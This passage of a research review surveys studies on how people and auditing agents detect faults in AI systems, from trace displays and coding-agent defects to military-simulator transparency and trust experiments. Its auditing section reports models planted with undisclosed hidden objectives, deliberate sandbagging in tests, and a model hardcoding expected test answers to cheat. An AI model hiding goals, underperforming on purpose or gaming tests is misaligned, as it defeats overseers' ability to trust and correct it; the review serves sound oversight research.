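The hypotheses may be more useful as instructions to an agent. When Yan and colleagues added ten of them to the instructions of an untrained agent playing France, its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. (The reported p-value of 0.006 fits 20 games per condition, not the ten that the paper describes. With ten it would be about 0.05.)

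### Faults that showed up during training

The second training run went badly, and the features showed this before the rewards did. The two runs earned similar rewards until batch 9 of 25, but from batch 6 a simple classifier using 20 features could tell which run a game came from, scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nearly all of the signal came from one feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the agent in the good run learned to use this tool. The training process cost about $30,000, and an engineer watching that feature could have stepped in three batches earlier than one watching only the rewards.

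This is a success for an internal feature with a readable name, but the researchers found the feature afterwards and had only one pair of runs. In the failing run the feature stayed flat, which is hard to recognise as a problem without a good run for comparison. The game records also show calls to the tool, so counting them might have given the same warning. Yan and colleagues leave comparisons with other monitoring methods to future work.

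The researchers found the agent's duplicate diary entries only because they were investigating its duplicate messages by hand. A feature had picked up the messages, which didn't surprise them because each message earned 0.02 points, compared with 1 point for gaining a territory that counts towards victory. A simple text search then confirmed that both kinds of duplication had increased late in training. A reviewer who saw "duplicate messages" on a list, recognised the cause and looked no further would have missed the diary entries.

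### Reviewing an agent's steps

Many agents show their users a trace, a record of the agent's steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well people find errors using different versions of a trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an agent that does tasks in a web browser.

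In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, ten gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

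The second study compared three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a written answer with links to supporting screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one met.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
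| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Answer with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Still, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart, which emphasizes the process most, did worst. A feature list could reassure people in the same way, since a list of sensible items looks like a sensible process. Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors.

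In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked an improved specification to the full trace and compared this combination with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Trace with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
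| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each display, according to counts worked out from the paper's averages. Accuracy was slightly higher with the specification because they rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the ordinary trace. With the specification, they were also quicker when they caught an error, but more confident when they missed one. The study had 12 participants, so none of these differences is precise.

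The green ticks may partly explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the specifications by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. A similar mark on a feature list, such as one showing that a feature is "expected", may discourage people from looking further.

### Confident about faulty code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed the same kind of misplaced confidence in people overseeing a coding agent. Each of their 36 participants, most of whom had intermediate programming skills, completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told all participants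 that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher in the tasks where they did.

Most of them had tried to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

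| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The table shows the biggest loss at this point, where people were willing to check but had no particular fault in mind.

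A feature list might help by suggesting what to test. An entry reading "refunds: 0" would point to the defect in the billing code. But five participants had evidence of a defect and didn't recognise it, so some reviewers would probably miss the entry too.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people respectively. Time spent on a task was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

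The participants saw their results after the first three tasks. In the second half they fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent, mainly because they targeted their tests better and understood the results better. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Vigilance may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

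### Searching for planted behaviour

Auditors have an advantage over these participants because they set out to find a hidden fault and have much more time. Their tools may also include the model's internal features. *AuditBench* describes a 2025 exercise in which researchers planted a hidden objective in a language model, and three of four human teams found it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes giving the same problem to an AI agent. The agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic had used the same problem to develop the agent. The company calls tools for reading the model's internals, together with a search of its training data, key to success, but its announcement gives no success rate without them.

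*AuditBench* makes that comparison across 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it was trained not to disclose. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Adding features from a sparse autoencoder helped little for any type of model. With the most successful tool, the agent reached 58 per cent without using the model's internals. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continued.

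The features made a clear difference in one case. Some models had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. For one version of this model, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts by chatting with it and in eight of 16 with the features. Features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Even in this case, two tools that used only the model's text succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

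In another case, the agent failed to use a feature that was closely related to the fault. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human reviewer could just as easily dismiss such a label as normal for a model that writes programs.

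The scoring was also generous, since the agent could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to recognise a model without one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models, and its auditors did much worse. A human team had 160 person-hours to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming in tests. The team caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three sound models, which had harmless oddities that looked suspicious. With more time and permission to retrain the models, the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the contest, and found no strong evidence that using them earlier would have changed the result.

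Planted behaviour may also differ from faults that arise without being planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use, such as a coding error that seemed to come from misleading names in the code. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to the instructions would change the behaviour, and ran the changed version to find out. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe a model's internal activity in sentences. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or any of the three families of predicting agent.

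The newer tools are still changing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims in one tool's output and improved its results on auditing tasks. They also found that training it for too long can worsen its results on some of those tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours they tested were simple, and that the tools may be better suited to more sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. To explain the result, they note that the tools' output nearly always included both the relevant part of the instructions and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Feature lists can have the same weakness. The entry "customer's surname" on the refund agent's list doesn't state how the surname affects what the agent does.

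## Simulator studies of operators who approve an agent's plan

In many simulators of military robots, an agent proposes a plan, such as a new route, and the operator accepts or rejects it, often before anything moves. The display can also show the agent's reasons for the plan and the outcome it predicts. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, vary how much the display explains, which they call agent transparency, to find out how much explanation helps.

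Most of these experiments draw on a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The model sorts the information an operator may need about an agent into three levels, shown here for the delivery robot.

| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
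|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing: its state, goal and proposed action | "Turning into Mill Lane to reach number 12" |
| 2 | Why: its reasoning and the limits it is working within | "Roadworks block the usual pavement" |
| 3 | What it expects, and with what uncertainty | "Four minutes late; the gate may be locked" |

A feature list covers only part of level 2. It shows what the agent's reasoning draws on but includes no plan or forecast. Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three levels. An operator in a hurry may manage with the proposed action and its likely result.

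The information is meant to help operators accept the agent's correct proposals and override the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Higher trust ratings alone therefore don't show that a display works.

### The convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments at the University of Central Florida, each with 60 participants whose average age was about 21. Participants supervised a convoy of one manned vehicle, one ground robot and one drone in a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route, such as fog or a bomb. When the convoy approached one, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour. The simulation paused while the participant decided whether to accept it.

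Participants also received messages from a commander. When a message reported that a danger had passed, the detour was unnecessary and participants were supposed to reject it. This applied to six of the 18 suggestions, which were spread over three half-hour missions. Between decisions, participants answered the commander's questions and watched camera pictures for threats. Five other recruits fell asleep during their sessions, three in the first experiment and two in the second.

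In the first experiment, one group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route. A second group also saw the reason, such as "dense fog". A third saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, for example one or six hours.

| First experiment, averages | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
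| Correct suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Time to reject a wrong suggestion | 7.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Time to accept a wrong suggestion | 8.0 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Showing a reason of two or three words next to the suggestion cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, and participants did not reject significantly more correct suggestions. This is a large benefit for so little text, especially as the map already showed the danger. The reason may have reminded people what to check, since someone who reads "dense fog" might remember the commander's message that the fog has lifted.

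Adding the age of the information undid most of this benefit. The researchers had explained what the time meant but not how to use it, so participants had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a six-hour-old report of fog was a reason to doubt the detour. Some evidently managed well, because six of the experiment's 12 perfect scores came from the group that also saw the age. This group averaged 14.7 correct decisions out of 18, which was not significantly below the 15.7 of the group that saw only the reason, though the difference in wrong acceptances was significant.

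### Reasons with weights

In the second experiment, the map also showed dangers on the detour. RoboLeader's explanation now listed several dangers and rated the weight of each in the recommendation as high, medium or low. A typical message listed a possible bomb (high), a possible sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). This format is much like a ranked feature list, although it explains a single suggestion. The third group again saw the age of each item.

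| Second experiment, averages | Recommendation only | With weighted reasons | With weighted reasons and their ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Correct suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Time to reject a wrong suggestion | 10.8 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Time to accept a wrong suggestion | 12.2 seconds | 14.4 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
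| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

No difference between the groups in this table was significant. Wrong acceptances were already down to one in six without the weighted reasons, so the reasons may have had little room to reduce them further. But participants also rejected almost a third of the correct suggestions, and the reasons didn't help with that either.

Even when no reasons were given, participants accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the first experiment. Signal detection measures, calculated here from the group averages, suggest that the fuller map mostly made participants more suspicious of suggestions in general and did less to help them tell right ones from wrong ones.

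| Experiment and display | Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct suggestions rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: recommendation only | 46% | 7% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| First: with reason | 81% | 9% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| First: with reason and age | 56% | 6% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Second: recommendation only | 83% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Second: with weighted reasons | 85% | 32% | 1.5 | −0.3 |
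| Second: with weighted reasons and ages | 75% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In the first experiment, seeing the reason made participants noticeably better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones. With the fuller map in the second experiment, participants told them apart about as well as they had without a reason, but were more inclined to reject suggestions. Wright and colleagues think their design encouraged rejection, because participants saw two pieces of information about the detour and only one about the planned route, which gave them more grounds to reject the detour.

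Suspicion of this kind causes many errors when most suggestions are correct. Participants in the second experiment averaged between 13.2 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18, while accepting every suggestion would have produced 12. If RoboLeader had been wrong only one time in five, and the group given no reasons had accepted correct and incorrect suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment, that group would have been right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for accepting everything.

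### Were the operators complacent?

Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong suggestion as a sign of complacency, particularly when the decision is quick. The decision times only weakly support this. In the first experiment, the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions was also the quickest when it did accept them. In the second, people with weighted reasons took longer to accept wrong suggestions than to correctly reject them, which the researchers interpret as honest mistakes made after some thought. When the ages were added, the two times were almost equal, which they interpret as possible complacency. Neither pattern was statistically firm.

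The same team also offered a competing explanation in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). They analysed eye movements and concluded that people without reasons were probably complacent, whereas those with the most information were more likely overwhelmed. The workload ratings don't fit this explanation well. In the first experiment, participants who saw the ages reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, and overall workload did not differ significantly between groups in either experiment.

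A simpler possibility is that many participants were unsure and chose the safer option. The researchers told everyone in the first experiment that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route. Accepting an unnecessary detour therefore put the convoy in no extra danger, while rejecting a necessary one could send it towards a bomb. In a feature check, the cautious choice is usually to reject, so an unsure operator might behave differently.

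The trust ratings are harder to explain away. In the first experiment, the group that caught the most wrong suggestions trusted RoboLeader least, although only the difference from the group that saw the ages was significant. It also rated the system less usable than the other two groups did. A company that chose the display operators trusted most could easily have chosen one that helped them less.

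### Planning for several vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) obtained more favourable results in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and for each mission an agent recommended a main plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and capabilities, and the third also added uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

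Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the rate of proper use, which is how often participants accepted the agent's recommendation when it was right. The rate was 76 per cent when participants saw only the plans, 87 per cent when they also saw the reasons, and 89 per cent when uncertainty was added, so most of the gain came from the reasons.

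An operator who approved every plan would score 100 per cent on proper use, though, and the usefulness of a feature check depends far more on how often people reject a bad proposal.

Bhaskara reviews five transparency studies, including the convoy experiments and those of Mercado and colleagues. Reasons generally improved performance, but results for anything beyond them were mixed:

- Operators in a study by Selkowitz and colleagues understood the situation better when the display added an agent's reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also added uncertainty.
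- Reasons increased trust in that study, whereas in Mercado and colleagues' experiment only the uncertainty information did.
- Stowers and colleagues reported the most correct acceptances with the fullest display, without giving statistics to support this. Participants rated the system as less usable once it included uncertainty.
- In an earlier route-planning study by Wright and colleagues, extra information made performance worse.

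Jessie Chen, first author of the three-level model, co-authored at least four of the five studies. The studies' agreement about reasons therefore comes largely from one research network, using students and simulators. It would be more convincing if it came from unconnected groups.

### Why extra information helped in one simulator and not another

The type of information probably matters more than the amount. Mercado and colleagues' fullest display showed what was uncertain and what it could affect (fog might change a vehicle's speed), which an operator can take into account when comparing two plans. RoboLeader's fullest display gave a figure in hours, and the operator had to work out what it implied. The review counts both displays as "high transparency" despite this difference.

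The tasks differed as well. Wright notes in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), the dissertation behind the convoy report, that Mercado and colleagues used a single task in a static environment. The convoy participants had to watch for threats and answer messages while the vehicles moved, so they had less attention for an ambiguous detail. Mercado and colleagues' participants also used all three displays and could learn what each addition was useful for, while each convoy participant saw only one display.

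Wright and colleagues conclude that reasons help most when operators have little information of their own. Their results fit this, but the second experiment changed the map, the length of the explanations and the balance of information about the two routes all at once, so it can't show which change made the reasons less useful. In that experiment, people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong suggestions, which is a reason to keep a list short.

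### Operators who can take over

Some operators can also step in after approving a plan. In *You just can't go around killing people*, Menkes, Amir and Hallak consider a trained agent, such as a self-driving car or a factory machine, whose operator can temporarily take control. The agent may continue following a poor or dangerous policy if the operator never takes over, but it is of little use if the operator takes over constantly. They formalize this trade-off and propose explanations designed to bring the number of takeovers closer to the best level.

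An explanation for this purpose has to help the operator predict when the agent will do badly. A feature list might help with that. For example, an operator who sees door colour on the delivery robot's list could send it out anyway and watch it closely on streets without red doors. This works only if someone is free to watch and can act in time, and it would miss faults that nobody has linked to a particular situation.

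### What carries over to a feature list

The agents in the convoy and multi-vehicle experiments had relevant reasons but were wrong because they lacked outside information. A feature list for RoboLeader would have read "bombs, snipers, fog", which any sensible reviewer would have accepted, yet a third of its suggestions were wrong. The convoy experiments measured whether people notice that a good reason no longer applies. In a feature check, the operator has to judge whether the reason was good in the first place, without a commander's message that gives the answer.

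The result for the age of information is still a useful warning to designers of such a list, who may be tempted to add columns for the attribution score, its margin of error, and the number of situations tested. An operator who reads "door colour: 0.31" without knowing whether 0.31 is high may be in much the same position as a participant who read that a report was four hours old. Wright and colleagues tested only one such addition, so other columns might do no harm, especially if operators learn how to use them.

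The simulators also gave people far more practice than the operator of a new delivery robot gets. Each convoy participant trained for about an hour and a half, had to score 90 per cent on a test, and then made 18 decisions about the same agent. The robot's operator makes only one decision about it, which covers every route the robot will later choose.

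## Experiments on trust and on accepting wrong outputs

In the first convoy experiment, the operators who caught the most wrong suggestions trusted RoboLeader least. Seeing an AI's features could make people better at judging its outputs, or more willing to accept all of them. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to include wrong outputs and record how people respond to them. Most of their experiments test single outputs, such as a price or a diagnosis, so they provide only indirect evidence about checking an agent's features.

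### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues varied the number of features in a model and whether people could see how it used them. In four experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway.

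Most participants also had help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used all eight features. Some people could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the price. In all but one case, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so differences in people's answers came from how the model was presented.

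In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of 12 more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two were unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, with three. The model predicted a price $700,000 higher for the invented apartment than for an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom, because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

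People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Participants would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its prices.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, so they corrected less of the mistake. The number of features had no strong effect on this. Results were less clear for the two-bathroom apartment, where seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price but made their estimates of the real selling price worse.

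| Experiment | People | Main change | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one-tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only, with an alert for some people | Yes without the alert, no significant difference with it |

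A short list therefore did not protect people from accepting wrong outputs. Length did matter for ordinary apartments, where people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but the pattern appeared in both of the first two experiments.

### Why visible weights might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that people who are busy with the model's numbers fail to notice that the apartment itself is odd. The third experiment fits this account. Participants priced all 12 apartments before they learned that there was a model, so they had a chance to notice the extra bathrooms first. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's price:

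weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a model price of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way toward the model's price, so their weight of advice is 0.25. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw the weights of the two-feature model and people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Seeing the weights also no longer made people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price.

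Another possible cause was that people in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights guessed well, and their high guesses may have pulled their own estimates up. The fourth experiment left out the guess, but the harm from visible weights remained. Some participants also saw a red alert saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The alert made people correct the price more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights largely disappeared. This held for the original three-bathroom apartment and for an even more unusual one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

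The alert is a useful remedy, but it doesn't prove that overload made people miss what was odd. Telling them exactly what is odd would help no matter why they had missed it, and a two-feature model has few weights to read. Perhaps seeing the formula also made the high price look justified.

The researchers used the weights to find the model's weakness. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. An operator doing a feature check has a similar task. The participants instead judged one case with the features beside it. The harm they suffered may not carry over to an operator who is looking for a weakness, though the experiments didn't test whether ordinary people can find one.

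### Clinicians with biased models

A wrong diagnosis matters more than a wrong price, and clinicians have expertise that could help them reject a model's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Healthcare Dive reports that the clinicians saw nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. For some cases, they also saw a model's ratings of the three diagnoses.

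The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray on which the model had based its rating. Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how the models changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

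| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models. Even this gain may be due to chance, because the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations had a similarly small effect with the standard model, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell a good model from a bad one.

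The heatmaps contained evidence of the bias. For patients over 80, they could highlight areas of low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that low density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model was responding to age instead of the lungs. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67 per cent of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, and the researchers suggested that text might work better than images.

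A feature list would name "patient's age" directly, so clinicians wouldn't have to infer it. They might still accept it, since pneumonia is common in old age and the error is in how much weight the model gives to age.

Heatmaps also added little in a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the last gain was not significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates the study among the more rigorous in its field.

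### Empty explanations

An explanation that doesn't help people find faults may still reassure them. In an old experiment at a library photocopier, 60 per cent of people let a stranger with a few pages go first when the stranger gave no reason. Agreement rose to 93 per cent when the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason, and to 94 per cent when the stranger gave a real one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect with an app that recommends meals (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019).

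Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw real explanations, which described the calculation and how certain the system was. A third saw placebo explanations ("placebic" in the paper), such as that the app needed users' details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

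| Number of people, out of 10 in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations raised stated trust almost as much as the real ones and left slightly more people feeling that they understood the system. With only ten people per group, the gap between no salads and four could arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised the best result from the recommended meal, which gave people who wanted the mother to lose weight some reason to follow the recommendation. The salad was also a defensible choice, so the experiment can't show whether empty explanations make people accept wrong advice.

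In a feature check, a tidy list headed "main factors" could also raise an operator's trust, even if the operator learns nothing from it. A company that compared operators who saw the list with operators who saw nothing would then attribute the rise in trust to the features, when any official-looking text might have produced it.

### Meaningless explanations

People react differently when an explanation is visibly odd. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students the answers of a simulated program that classified pictures as cats or dogs. Each student reviewed 40 pictures, and the program was right on either 95 or 70 per cent of them. Some students saw highlights on telling features such as ears and snouts, others saw highlights on the background or on nondescript patches of fur, and the rest saw no highlights.

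The students then predicted whether the program would be right on 50 new pictures and estimated its overall accuracy. Those who had seen meaningless highlights expected it to do significantly worse than those who had seen no highlights, although both groups had watched it give equally accurate answers. Students who had seen meaningful highlights did not expect it to do better than those who had seen none.

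Nourani and colleagues describe this as underestimating the system, which is fair for new pictures of the same kind. In a feature check, though, a company should hope for this reaction. If a program recognised dogs by the grass behind them, its good record would be a poor guide to how well it would do indoors. The students discounted some of the system's good record because the highlights made no sense to them. However, the researchers helped them notice this by asking after every picture how well the highlighted areas explained the answer.

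In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues also found that explanations without substance can make people less likely to follow an AI. They asked people to say whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. A smaller share of these people followed the AI than of those who saw no explanation. People may be persuaded by a vague reason that gives them nothing to object to, but resist one they can compare with what they know about pets or pop songs.

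### Data scientists and a scrambled ranking

Of these experiments, the one in *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is the most like a feature check. The researchers surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. All of them saw charts ranking the model's features by importance, and explanations of single predictions. For about half, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top and the most important at the bottom.

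People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model, the data or the charts, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, only 18.3 per cent rated its readiness low and 14.2 per cent were neutral.

This result is discouraging for the feature check. The participants knew the field, the ranking covered the whole model, and the final question was close to the one an operator has to answer. They noticed that something was off, but it didn't affect their decision. Some rationalized what they saw. One person with scrambled charts listed education, a full-time job, marriage and race as signs of a high income, and concluded that this "makes actual sense". Others relied on the model's performance figures or on their own experience with similar figures.

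Many participants also misunderstood the charts. Only 1.9 per cent could accurately explain the scores in the overall ranking, and 48 per cent didn't understand them at all. Experience helped somewhat, as people who had used machine learning for longer were less willing to put the model to use. So were those who read the charts more accurately.

The researchers had earlier watched 11 data scientists explore the same data and charts in person. The data had several planted problems, including the filled-in average age (here 38) that Chen and colleagues later used with their simulated reviewers. Four of the 11 noticed something odd about the age value. One participant who didn't pursue it said that age 38 seemed to have the most positive influence on income and was "not sure why", but decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems they were asked about, while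 rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A later experiment suggests that people can rely on such charts instead of investigating. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 practitioners questions about a model and its data. Those with explanatory charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without them, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem and took more effort. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident and more sceptical.

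### Explanations that nobody reads

Some people barely look at an AI's explanation. For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person made a prediction, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Most participants also saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

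In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who were shown it, 87 per cent did not follow it. In nearly 45 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation before making their final choice.

The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. In general, when the AI supported their first choice, people made their final decision in a little over half the time they otherwise took. An operator who already believes that the delivery robot is sound may likewise skim its feature list and miss door colour.

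Skimming did not obviously reduce accuracy in this task, since quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones. Participants were right 65.5 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3 per cent afterwards. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time, so participants would have done about as well by copying every suggestion.

### Agreement with correct outputs and recovery from wrong ones

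Overall accuracy combines people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs, so it can hide what an explanation does. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report two figures instead. Agreement is how often people choose the AI's answer when it is correct. Recovery is how often they reject a wrong answer and find the right one themselves.

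First, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which a pattern has a missing piece. They answered each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

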